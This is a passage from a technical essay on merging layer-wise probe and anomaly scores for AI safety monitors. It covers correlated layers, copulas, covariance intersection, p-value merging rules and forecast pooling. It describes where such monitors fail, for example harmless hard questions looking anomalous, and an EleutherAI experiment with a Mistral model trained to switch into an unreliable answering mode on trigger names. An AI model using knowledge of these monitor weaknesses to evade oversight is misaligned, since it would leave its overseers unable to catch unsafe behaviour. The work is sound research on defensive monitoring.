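To see why the negative weight works, suppose a piece of chemistry homework raises both layers' scores by 2 above the average safe case, while a typical unsafe case raises the stronger layer's score by 2 and the weaker layer's by 1.5. The stronger layer alone gives both cases the same score. Equal weights rank the homework as more unsafe, at 4 against 3.5. The best weights rank the unsafe case higher, giving it 0.65 × 2 − 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.85 and the homework 0.65 × 2 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.70. When both layers are high by the same amount, shared noise is a likely explanation, and the negative weight subtracts some of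 it.

For any two layers, the second adds this much to the first layer's d′²:

(δ₂ − ρδ₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

If the noise raises the first score by one unit, we expect it to raise the second by ρ units. The numerator therefore measures how far the second layer's separation is from the value we would predict using the first layer alone. With δ = (2, 1.5), the second layer adds nothing at ρ = 0.75, because 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

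| ρ | Best weight on the weaker layer, if the stronger one gets 1 | d′² with best weights | d′² with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 6.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 4.33 | 4.08 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.46 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 0.95 | −0.70 | 5.64 | 3.14 |

As ρ rises from 0 to 0.75, the combination gets worse because the second layer increasingly repeats the first. Above 0.75, more correlation improves it, provided the developer is willing to use a negative weight and can estimate ρ accurately enough to set it. With equal weights, more correlation never helps, and above 0.53 the combination does worse than the stronger layer alone. If the two layers are equally good, equal weights are always best, so any positive correlation hurts.

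Lee and colleagues' results show the same kind of noise subtraction inside a single layer, with individual activations in place of layer scores. A probe that used only the difference between the two class means, like the mass-mean probe described earlier, had a mean AUROC of 0.834. After the researchers removed that direction, a classifier trained on the rest of the activations did no better than chance (0.499). Adding just four of the remaining directions to the mean difference raised the AUROC to 0.891, and a classifier based on Σ⁻¹δ with a stabilized estimate of Σ reached 0.920. The other directions were not useful on their own, but they helped remove noise from the mean difference. Regularized logistic regression, which makes no Gaussian assumption, reached 0.952, so the formula doesn't capture everything. The researchers' tests also rejected an exact Gaussian distribution for both classes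 in all nine combinations.

A plain average across layers can't subtract one layer's score from another's. Lee and colleagues found that averaging the probes from all layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.944, below the 0.952 of the best single layer. We would expect this from the two-layer example when weaker, highly correlated layers get the same weight as the best one.

Choosing layers that are further apart can improve an average. In an invented example, the best layer has a separation of 2 and its neighbour has 1.95, with ρ = 0.95. Their plain average has a d′² of 4.00, no better than the best layer alone. Replacing the neighbour with a more distant layer that has a separation of 1.6 and a ρ of 0.5 would raise this to 4.32, so a developer might prefer the weaker layer. This may also help explain why Hollinsworth and colleagues spread their six layers evenly through the network, although a distant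 layer is useful in an average only if it is still reasonably good at the task.

### Using the covariance without unsafe examples

A developer who has only safe examples can estimate Σ but not δ. They can still measure how unusual a set of layer scores is, using the squared Mahalanobis distance (s − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ₀). With two layers and ρ = 0.9, scores one standard deviation above average at both layers give a squared distance of 1.05. If one score is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, the squared distance is 20. The individual scores are equally extreme in both cases, but the second combination is more unusual because the two scores normally rise and fall together.

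*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested this on BERT and similar language models, which are older and much smaller than current ones. The task was to detect texts from a different dataset than the model's training data. Each layer produced an anomaly score, and the rule for combining the scores was fitted only on normal examples. Across more than 180 pairs of datasets and several kinds of anomaly score, the plain average of the layers' scores had a mean AUROC of 0.84, the same as the last layer alone. The Mahalanobis distance on the layer scores reached 0.88. An isolation forest, which measures how many random splits of the data it takes to separate a case from the rest, reached 0.92.

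The benefit of accounting for covariance between layers varied with the type of score. When the layer scores were themselves Mahalanobis distances, their plain average had an AUROC of 0.74, and accounting for covariance raised this to 0.90, still below the last layer's 0.92. With a different anomaly score, based on how central a text is among the training examples, the plain average did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance across layers (0.84 against 0.81). Disagreement between layers was therefore useful evidence in only some of these tests.

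### General rules for dependent alarms

A single ρ for each pair of layers may not describe how they behave on extreme cases. Two layers could have nearly unrelated scores on ordinary conversations and still both score very high on chemistry homework. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, those rare joint mistakes matter more than the correlation over all safe cases. Some fusion rules can represent any pattern of dependence between yes/no detectors, but they need many more parameters than the Gaussian model.

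*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, the 1992 paper by Kam, Zhu and Gray, uses the Bahadur-Lazarsfeld expansion. This starts from the probability that a pattern of alarms would have if the detectors were independent and multiplies it by a correction:

1 + Σ ρ_ij z_i z_j + Σ ρ_ijk z_i z_j z_k + … + ρ_12…L z_1 z_2 … z_L

Here z_i is detector i's output (1 for an alarm, 0 for silence) minus its average, divided by its standard deviation. The first sum runs over all pairs of detectors, the second over all triples, and so on. Each coefficient ρ is the average of the corresponding product of z's within one class. The fusion rule takes the ratio of the corrected probabilities for unsafe and safe cases. If every coefficient is zero, the corrections disappear, leaving Chair and Varshney's rule.

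Take two detectors like A in the previous section, each with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If both fire, independence gives a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. For an alarm, z is 1/3 in the unsafe class and 3 in the safe class, so the corrected ratio is

81 × (1 + ρ_unsafe/9) / (1 + 9ρ_safe)

If both correlations are 1, the second detector is a copy of the first and the ratio stays at 9. At 0.5 the ratio is 16. At 0.28, the correlation Gorbett and colleagues measured between the errors of probes on two different models, it is 24. Even a modest correlation therefore removes most of the second alarm's value. Almost all of the reduction comes from ρ_safe. Independent detectors would rarely raise a false alarm together, so a small correlation makes joint false alarms several times more common. Joint detections of unsafe cases are already common, so they become only slightly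 more frequent.

Each subset of two or more detectors has its own coefficient in each class, so two detectors need one coefficient per class and L detectors need 2^L − L − 1. That number roughly doubles with every detector added. Six layers need 57 coefficients per class, and forty need about 1.1 trillion.

Keeping only the pairwise correlations and setting the higher-order ones to zero can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose four detectors each have a false-positive rate of 0.1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5 among safe cases. If exactly one detector fires, the shortened correction factor is −0.33, so the rule assigns that pattern a negative probability.

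Even the pair coefficients are hard to estimate at the low false-positive rates that safety monitors need. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, each will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 safe cases. Each case in which both fire adds about 0.1 to the estimated correlation, so three joint alarms instead of two would raise the estimate from about 0.2 to 0.3.

Copulas offer a different way to describe dependence. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of several scores into one joint distribution. By a result called Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be written as

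F(s₁, …, s_L) = C(F₁(s₁), …, F_L(s_L))

where F_ℓ gives the share of cases that score below s_ℓ at layer ℓ and C is the copula. A developer can then model each layer's scores separately, whatever shape they have, and choose C to match how the layers move together. The Gaussian copula needs one correlation for each pair of layers, which is L(L − 1)/2 in total. Other standard copulas can represent scores that become extreme together, but many of them describe all the layers with a single parameter.

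A vine copula is more flexible because it builds the joint distribution from two-variable copulas, each of which can describe a different kind of dependence. For layers 10, 20 and 30, it could use one copula for layers 10 and 20, another for layers 20 and 30, and a third for the dependence between layers 10 and 30 that remains once the score at layer 20 is known. The third copula is needed even though the network computes layer 30 from layer 20, because the score at layer 20 is a single number that leaves out most of the information in that layer's vector.

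A vine still needs only L(L − 1)/2 pair copulas, but the developer must also choose which pairs to join first, and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with L.

| Layers | Pair copulas, or pairwise correlations | Bahadur-Lazarsfeld coefficients | Possible vines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 57 | 23,040 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 40 | 780 | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 10²⁵⁹ |

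All these numbers are for one class, and a developer needs a separate set for the other. Even going through every pair of layers can be too much work. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), which combines statistics from a network's layers, makes pairwise statistics optional because using all of them becomes inefficient beyond a few tens of layers.

In *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas*, Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) avoid searching through all the vines by joining the most strongly dependent pairs first, then choose the best type of copula for each pair from a list of up to 40. But because their sensors send only yes/no decisions, the fusion rule must still compute the probability of each of the 2^L patterns of alarms. With continuous layer scores, a developer can skip that step and evaluate the joint density directly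 at the observed scores.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data from three sensors. A vine with mixed types of copula fitted the data well, while a statistical test rejected three standard copulas, including the Gaussian one. The vine-based rule detected signals much better than Chair and Varshney's rule, which assumes independence and did worse than random guessing on highly correlated data. When the sensors had correlated measurement noise, however, the vine-based rule was only slightly better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task.

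A vine copula for six layers has 15 pair copulas. Fitting them to safe cases is feasible, because ordinary traffic can supply as many safe cases as a developer wants. The developer must also fit another 15 to unsafe cases, and may have only a few hundred of those.

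## Combining layers when their dependence is unknown

Some rules for combining evidence need no estimate of how the sources depend on each other. Engineers developed one such rule, covariance intersection, for sensor networks, and statisticians developed several for p-values. Many of these rules keep their guarantees under any dependence, but they do so by discarding evidence. For the layers of one network, they often discard more than necessary, because a developer can score the same safe conversations at every layer and measure how the scores vary together.

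### Double counting in sensor networks

Suppose two robots are tracking a car. Robot A sends its position estimate to robot B, which merges the two estimates and sends the result back. If A treats the reply as new evidence, it counts its own measurements twice and becomes too confident. Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck explain in *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations* that loops in a network can make it impossible to separate shared data from new data. Estimates are also correlated if the sensors start from the same prior information, or if the car swerves at random and throws off every sensor's prediction in the same way. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the errors of cooperating robots are routinely not independent.

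Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection for this problem in 1997. Each source i supplies an estimate x_i and a covariance matrix Σ_i that describes its error. If the errors were independent, the inverse covariances would add:

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₁⁻¹ + Σ₂⁻¹

Covariance intersection replaces the sum with a weighted average, where ω is between 0 and 1:

Σ⁻¹ = ωΣ₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)Σ₂⁻¹

x = Σ(ωΣ₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)Σ₂⁻¹x₂)

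If source 2 is a copy of source 1, the sum halves the stated variance, while the weighted average correctly leaves it unchanged. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests choosing the ω that minimizes either the trace (the total variance) or the determinant of the fused covariance.

The rule comes with a guarantee, which *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states precisely. If neither source understates its own error, the fused estimate doesn't understate its error either, whatever the correlation. For single numbers with variances v₁ and v₂, the proof is short. The fused error has its largest variance when the two errors are perfectly correlated, and that variance is

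v²(ω/√v₁ + (1 − ω)/√v₂)²

where v is the variance that the rule reports. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this is at most v²(ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂), which equals v.

Covariance intersection works well when the sources are precise about different things. Suppose one sensor locates the car with an error variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other sensor has variances of 9 and 1. With ω = 0.5, the fused variance is 1.8 in each direction, for a total of 3.6, compared with 10 for either sensor alone. If the errors were known to be independent, the fused variance would be 0.9 in each direction.

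### Why the worst case leaves one layer

A layer score is a single number, so two layers can't be precise in different directions. To apply the rule, take a layer with separation δ and a within-class standard deviation of 1. Subtract the mean safe score and divide by δ. The result averages 0 for safe cases and 1 for unsafe ones, so it is an estimate of the case's class with variance 1/δ². For two layers, covariance intersection then gives

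d′² = ωδ₁² + (1 − ω)δ₂²

A weighted average can't exceed its larger term, so the best choice is to put all the weight on the better layer. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that fusion does this, returning the more certain estimate and ignoring the other.

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, no rule can guarantee better detection than the strongest layer alone when the dependence between layers is unknown. With separations of 2 and 1.5, the stronger layer alone achieves a d′² of 4.00 at every ρ. The second layer adds nothing at ρ = 0.75, so if ρ might be 0.75, no rule can guarantee a d′² above 4.00. The same is true for any number of layers, since all the weaker ones might be noisy copies of the strongest.

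Engineers can safely overstate a source's variance but not the correlation between sources, as *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) notes. A developer who assumes ρ = 0.95 for these two layers would give the weaker one a weight of −0.70 and expect a d′² of 5.64. If the true ρ is 0.5, the combination has a d′² of about 1.2, far below the 4.00 of the stronger layer alone.

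*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) derives the rule that is best for the least favourable correlation. In its two-dimensional example, this rule differs from covariance intersection, which isn't the maximum-likelihood estimate at any correlation. When each source provides a single number, both rules use only the more precise source.

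How much performance this caution loses depends on the true correlation. Two independent layers with separations of 2 and 1.5 would have reached a d′² of 6.25. But for Lee and colleagues, keeping only the best of their five neighbouring layers would have lowered AUROC by just 0.002.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows how well each layer performs, which can change on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that estimate how reliable a language model's answers are. Across six models, layers performed about equally well on data like the training data, but early and final layers got much worse on unfamiliar data. Middle layers declined less in five of the models, and later layers declined less in the sixth. A middle layer therefore seems the safer choice when several layers look equally good in testing.

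### What partial knowledge of the correlation buys

The usual objection to covariance intersection is that the dependence between sources is rarely completely unknown. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic because the method cannot use independent information in the sources. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) describes the remedy in general terms, saying that any assumption about the correlation reduces the possibilities the rule must cover. Split covariance intersection divides each source's error into a part that may be correlated with other sources and a part known to be independent, and it applies the conservative treatment only to the first part.

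For the two layers above, even a rough range for ρ can be enough.

| What the developer knows about ρ | Weight on the weaker layer, if the stronger one gets 1 | Guaranteed d′² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.00 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 4.33 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0 | 4.00 |
| At least 0.9 | −0.46 | 4.47 |

A range helps only if it excludes 0.75, the point where the weaker layer's best weight changes sign.

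This knowledge is easier to get for layers than for robots, because every safe conversation produces a score at every layer. A developer can therefore measure the correlation between layers' scores on safe cases as accurately as ordinary traffic allows. The correlation on unsafe cases remains uncertain, but it matters less for the false-positive rate.

### P-values from safe cases

A developer can also avoid the Gaussian model and ask how unusual each layer score would be for a safe case. This requires a set of n known safe cases that the probes didn't train on. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use what statisticians call the conformal p-value:

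p_ℓ = (1 + number of safe cases scoring at least s_ℓ at layer ℓ) / (1 + n)

If 49 of 999 safe cases score at least as high as the new case, its p-value is 50/1,000 = 0.05. A new safe case has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, and at most a 1 per cent chance of getting one of 0.01 or less, and so on for any other threshold. Flagging cases with p ≤ 0.001 therefore keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below 0.1 per cent. P-values also put all layers on one scale, even if one layer's raw scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from −50 to 50.

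Flagging a case whenever any layer has p ≤ 0.05 is the OR rule again. With 12 independent layers, it would flag 46 per cent of safe cases.

### Rules for merging p-values

Suppose all 12 layers are exact copies of each other, and each gives p = 0.05. Together they provide no more evidence than one layer, so the correct combined p-value is 0.05.

**Fisher's method** adds the logarithms of the layers' p-values to get F = −2 Σ ln p_ℓ. For safe cases and independent layers, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. In this example F is 71.9. If the layers were independent, a value that high would occur in about one in a million safe cases, so Fisher's method turns 1-in-20 evidence into 1-in-a-million evidence. A developer who set the threshold for a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 12 per cent of safe cases.

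**Bonferroni's rule** multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers, giving 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. It is valid under any dependence because the chance that at least one layer raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This sum is almost exact when the layers are independent and the p-values are small, but it is twelve times too large when the layers are identical.

**The Cauchy combination** transforms each p-value and takes the average:

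T = (1/L) Σ tan(π(0.5 − p_ℓ)),  p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

For a safe case, each transformed value follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, and so does the average of identical copies. The rule is therefore exact when the layers are independent or identical, and it returns 0.05 here. Between these extremes it is approximate. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) reports that the rule is valid for a wide range of dependence structures but that it raised too many false alarms in some simulations.

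**The harmonic mean**, L / Σ(1/p_ℓ), also gives 0.05 in this example. Unlike the Cauchy combination, it needs a correction to be valid even when the p-values are independent. Multiplying it by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of layers makes it valid under any dependence. For 12 layers the factor is about 4.8, which raises the result to 0.24.

Other averages need correction factors too. *MATCH* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for complex data, lists a factor of 2 for the arithmetic mean and e ≈ 2.72 for the geometric mean. Fisher's F depends only on the geometric mean of the p-values, so multiplying that mean by e gives a version of Fisher's method safe under any dependence. In the example, this version gives a p-value of 0.14, while the standard method gives one in a million.

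The table adds Simes's rule and a case in which one layer has p = 0.001 and the other eleven have p = 0.5. Simes's rule takes the smallest value of L × p₍ᵢ₎/i, where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the L p-values.

| Rule | All 12 layers at 0.05 | One at 0.001, eleven at 0.5 | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.000001 | 0.22 | Independent layers |
| Bonferroni | 0.60 | 0.012 | Any dependence |
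| Simes | 0.05 | 0.012 | Independent layers and many kinds of dependence |
| Simes × 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.037 | Any dependence |
| Cauchy | 0.05 | 0.012 | Independent or identical layers, and many cases between |
| Harmonic mean × 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.056 | Any dependence |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.14 | 0.81 | Any dependence |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.10 | 0.92 | Any dependence |

*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) shows that, within two broad families of rules, only the Cauchy combination and Simes's rule need the same threshold for independent and for identical p-values. That makes them natural choices when the dependence is somewhere between those two cases. In *MATCH*'s simulations, which combined 20 p-values, the Cauchy combination detected the most true effects, followed by the smallest p-value and then the harmonic mean.

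In the Cauchy combination, however, a layer where a case looks extremely ordinary can cancel another layer's strong alarm, because a p-value of 0.999 subtracts 318 from the sum and a p-value of 0.001 adds 318. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some layers of an image classifier separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but with scores in the opposite direction from the one expected. Such a layer would give many unfamiliar images p-values near 1. Counting both extremes as unusual, with 2 × min(p, 1 − p), avoids the problem but doubles the p-value of an alarm in the expected direction.

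A developer who has likelihood ratios can average them instead of multiplying them. Among safe cases, a likelihood ratio averages 1, which makes it what statisticians call an e-value. The mean of several ratios also averages 1, however dependent they are, so it exceeds 1,000 in at most 0.1 per cent of safe cases. If detector A from the earlier example and two copies of it all fire, the average is 9, which is correct. But if A, B and C are independent and all fire, the average is only 16, while the correct ratio is 2,160.

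### Measuring the dependence instead of guarding against it

These corrections are most useful to someone who has only the p-values, such as a researcher combining results from published studies. A developer with access to the network can instead set the threshold on real safe traffic, as with summed log-likelihood ratios. To do this with p-values, the developer calculates F for each conversation in a second safe set, then computes the conformal p-value of a new case's F against these values. The result is about 0.05 if the 12 layers are copies of each other, and close to Fisher's chi-square result if they are independent.

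Using a combined score also takes less data than Bonferroni's rule when false alarms must be rare. The smallest possible conformal p-value with n safe cases is 1/(n + 1), so a combined score can reach a p-value of 0.001 with 999 safe cases. With 12 layers, Bonferroni's rule requires at least one layer to reach 0.001/12, which takes 11,999 safe cases.

With the false-positive rate set this way, the rules differ only in how they rank cases. Fisher's method favours cases that are mildly unusual at many layers, while Bonferroni, Simes and Cauchy favour cases that are very unusual at one layer. Which is better depends on what the unsafe cases look like, which can't be learned from safe data.

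### Experiments with image classifiers

Researchers have tested these rules mostly on out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data. Magesh and colleagues took two image classifiers and, without training anything on unfamiliar images, calculated two kinds of anomaly score at each of four or five layers, plus one score from the output. They combined the resulting 9 or 11 p-values using a rule close to Simes's, corrected for arbitrary dependence, and added a margin in case the set of calibration images was unlucky. With enough calibration images, the false-positive rate stays below the chosen limit with high probability for the particular set in use, not just on average over possible sets.

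The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the unfamiliar images came from four other collections. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the combination detected 97.0 to 98.0 per cent of unfamiliar images on one of the networks, a ResNet34. Using several layers clearly improved one kind of score, the Mahalanobis distance, which detected 82.8 to 91.0 per cent with only the second-last layer and 87.9 to 98.1 per cent with five layers combined.

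It is less clear that the merging rule helped. For the other kind of score, which measures unusual correlations between a layer's features, Magesh and colleagues also report results for a plain sum over layers. On CIFAR-10, the sum and the p-value rule differed by at most half a percentage point in all eight tests. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the p-value rule caught 8 to 29 percentage points fewer of the unfamiliar images than the sum did on the ResNet34. On the other network, the two methods caught about the same number.

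Their comparison with "naive averaging" doesn't settle the matter either, because that baseline is a majority vote, which flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. It caught 81 to 91 per cent on the ResNet34. Different layers detected different images, so often only a minority of scores exceeded their thresholds. A true average would have taken into account how high those few scores were, which a vote ignores. All these results are also for a false-positive rate a hundred times higher than the 0.1 per cent that a safety monitor might allow.

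In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared five merging rules across the layers of a ResNet-18. Each layer's score was the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images missed when the rule is set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of familiar ones. Researchers in this area call this share FPR95 because they treat familiar images as the positive class. "BH" is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which flags the same cases as Simes's rule.

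| Rule | Missed, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Missed, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.1% | 0.958 | 67.8% | 0.834 |
| Fisher | 7.5% | 0.969 | 34.8% | 0.933 |
| Cauchy | 9.5% | 0.978 | 41.6% | 0.928 |
| BH | 10.7% | 0.845 | 45.6% | 0.888 |

Fisher's method misses the fewest images, even though it wrongly assumes that the layers of a network are independent. But the paper describes flagging an image when F exceeds the chi-square threshold. With correlated layers, that threshold flags more than 5 per cent of familiar images, which would make Fisher's method look better than it is. Some of the miss rates also can't be right as stated. The paper reports that the BH rule missed 20.7 per cent of texture images at 5 per cent false alarms, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.75, but it reports an AUROC of 0.65.

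AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is the fairer way to compare Fisher and Cauchy. Using multiple layers raises AUROC slightly on CIFAR-10 and by a large amount on CIFAR-100, and the two rules score close to each other on both datasets.

### Averaging a few chosen layers

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) used a plain average and concentrated on choosing the layers. They worked mainly with CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. At each layer, they measured how confidently the model matched an image to one of 1,000 class names, and treated low confidence as a sign that the image was unfamiliar. They then averaged up to five layers, always including the last.

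They chose the layers using only familiar images. For each combination of layers, they averaged each image's scores across those layers and plotted a histogram of the averages. They kept the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy, meaning the averages were most concentrated in a few bins. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images missed at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, for the last layer alone and for the average over the chosen layers.

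| Unfamiliar images | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 34% → 12% | 31% → 16% | 25% → 25% |
| SUN (scenes) | 41% → 29% | 37% → 46% | 30% → 29% |
| Places (scenes) | 47% → 36% | 44% → 36% | 36% → 35% |
| Textures | 61% → 39% | 57% → 26% | 59% → 59% |
| Average | 46% → 29% | 42% → 31% | 37% → 37% |

Averaging helped the two smaller models a lot, but not the largest. For ViT-B/16, it also made one of the four collections harder to detect. Random choices of layers gave much more varied results than the entropy rule but did about as well on average, so most of the benefit seems to come from simply using several layers. The best combinations also depended on the familiar data. Only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal-VOC, another image collection.

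The paper offers a mathematical explanation for these gains: averaging reduces the variance of the scores on unfamiliar images. It states that the variance of the average of n layers is below

(1/n²) Σ σ_ℓ²

where σ_ℓ² is the variance at layer ℓ. For this to hold, the covariances between layers have to add up to less than zero, and the paper assumes that none is positive. But if five layers each have a variance of 1, the bound is 0.20, while the variance of their average is 0.60 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.92 at ρ = 0.9.

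To support the assumption, Meza De la Jara and colleagues note that, by one measure, activations are less similar in layers that are further apart. But low similarity doesn't imply negative covariance, and the measure compares activations, not scores. They also found that CLIP's layers broadly agree on which class an image belongs to, which makes positive correlation more likely.

The paper also claims that averaging makes the gap between the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar images larger than at any single layer. This is impossible, because averaging the scores also averages the gaps. Averaging can still improve detection if it reduces the variance enough to outweigh the smaller gap, which can happen even when layers are positively correlated. The error doesn't affect the measured gains, but the proof doesn't explain them or give a reason to expect them in other models.

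A follow-up, *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026), chooses layers separately for each image. A small network called a router uses the image's features to pick one combination of up to nine layers, and the system averages their scores. On ViT-B/16 it missed 18.9 per cent of unfamiliar images, while the best fixed combination missed about 33.5 per cent.

However, the router needs unfamiliar images for training, so the researchers retrieved web images of things outside the familiar classes. When they instead made artificial outliers from familiar images, the miss rate rose to about 27 per cent, so roughly half of the improvement came from the web images. A safety monitor would similarly need a varied collection of unsafe or at least strange conversations, and the router could learn to rely on layers that work on those conversations but fail on a new attack.

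### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

A low p-value means that few safe cases score as high, provided that safe traffic still resembles the cases used to calculate it. It isn't the probability that a case is unsafe, and the share of alerts that are correct can vary widely even when the p-values are equally valid. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is unsafe and a monitor flags every conversation with p ≤ 0.001. Out of a million conversations, it flags about 1,000 safe ones. If it also catches 500 of the 1,000 unsafe ones, a third of its alerts are correct. If unsafe conversations look no more unusual than safe ones, it catches about one of them, and about one alert in a thousand is correct.

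The difference matters most for anomaly scores, which measure strangeness without unsafe examples. EleutherAI tested such scores on Mistral 7B, a language model it had trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with another. The detectors learned what accurate answering looks like from easy questions only, then had to recognize the rule-of-thumb mode on hard questions with new names.

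Combining Mahalanobis distances across layers gave an average AUROC of 0.87, the best result among methods that score each case as it arrives. The AUROC was above 0.98 on most datasets but much lower on a few. A method that also used statistics of the whole unlabelled test set reached an average of 0.94.

In activations from a dataset about city populations, the strongest direction of variation at layer 16 separated the two modes of answering. The second-strongest separated easy questions from hard ones, even when the model answered accurately. Distance from the easy examples grows along both directions, so a harder question can look anomalous even when nothing is wrong. Combining more layers doesn't remove this error if hard questions look unusual at all of them.

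## Averaging forecasts that share information

A p-value doesn't give the probability that a case is unsafe. Statisticians have studied how to merge several probabilities for the same event since at least 1961, mostly for panels of human experts. Their rules also work for layers if we treat each layer's probe as a forecaster. The best rule depends on how much information the forecasters share. If they share nearly all of it, some kind of average is right. If each has separate evidence, the combined probability should usually be further from the base rate than the average is.

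### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose the probes at layers 10, 20 and 30 give probabilities of 10, 25 and 70 per cent that a case is unsafe. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the same numbers as three weather models' probabilities that a hurricane will hit Miami.

The **linear pool** is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that sum to one. Equal weights give 35 per cent. The six-layer average that Hollinsworth and colleagues use is a linear pool.

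The **logarithmic pool** averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and turns the result back into a probability. The three log-odds are −2.20, −1.10 and 0.85. Their average is −0.82, which corresponds to 31 per cent.

The **logit aggregator** multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a before turning it back:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × (1/L) Σ ln(p_ℓ/(1 − p_ℓ))

With a = 2, the log-odds become −1.63 and the probability falls to 16 per cent. Neyman reports that a = 2 has worked well on real human forecasts.

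The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one layer disagrees strongly with the rest. If one layer gives 90 per cent and five others give 0.1 per cent, the linear pool is 15 per cent and the logarithmic pool is 0.5 per cent. Neyman defends the logarithmic pool with a story about a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw a monster. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of only about 50 per cent, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95 per cent, because the experts' very low probabilities affect the logarithmic pool more.

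The experts gave low probabilities after examining the evidence, but a probe's output may be low only because the probe couldn't detect a signal. If 0.1 per cent is the base rate, the five layers in the example above provide no evidence either way, yet they still lower the logarithmic pool from 90 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The case for the logarithmic pool is therefore weaker when some layers can't detect the behaviour at all.

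### One coin flip or two

Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because a forecaster's log-odds equal the log-odds of the base rate plus the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence they have seen. Averaging several forecasters' log-odds gives the view of someone who has seen an average amount of evidence. We should average or add the evidence depending on whether the forecasters saw the same thing.

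Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters predict whether the next flip will be heads. Before seeing any flips, both say 1/2. Each then sees one flip come up heads and moves to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right forecast is 3/4. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool give 2/3 in either case.

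The logarithmic pool therefore needs a correction in the second case. Moving a pooled probability further from the base rate is called extremizing. Here, a = 1.58 moves it from 2/3 to 3/4. Adding the two forecasters' evidence in full would mean a = 2, which gives 4/5. That is too high because the two flips, though separate observations, aren't conditionally independent given the result of the next flip. All three depend on the coin's unknown bias, and the first two have a within-class correlation of 0.25.

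Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a version in which 4/5 is the correct combined forecast. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Each sees a different flip land heads and says 2/3. Once we know which coin it is, one flip gives no information about the other, so the evidence from the two flips adds in full.

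In all these cases both reports are 2/3, so no rule that uses only the reports can find the right answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves a related limit for forecasters who each receive a Gaussian signal. If we don't know whether the signals are identical or independent, we can't know whether to leave the average unchanged or extremize it a lot.

### How overlap determines the amount of extremizing

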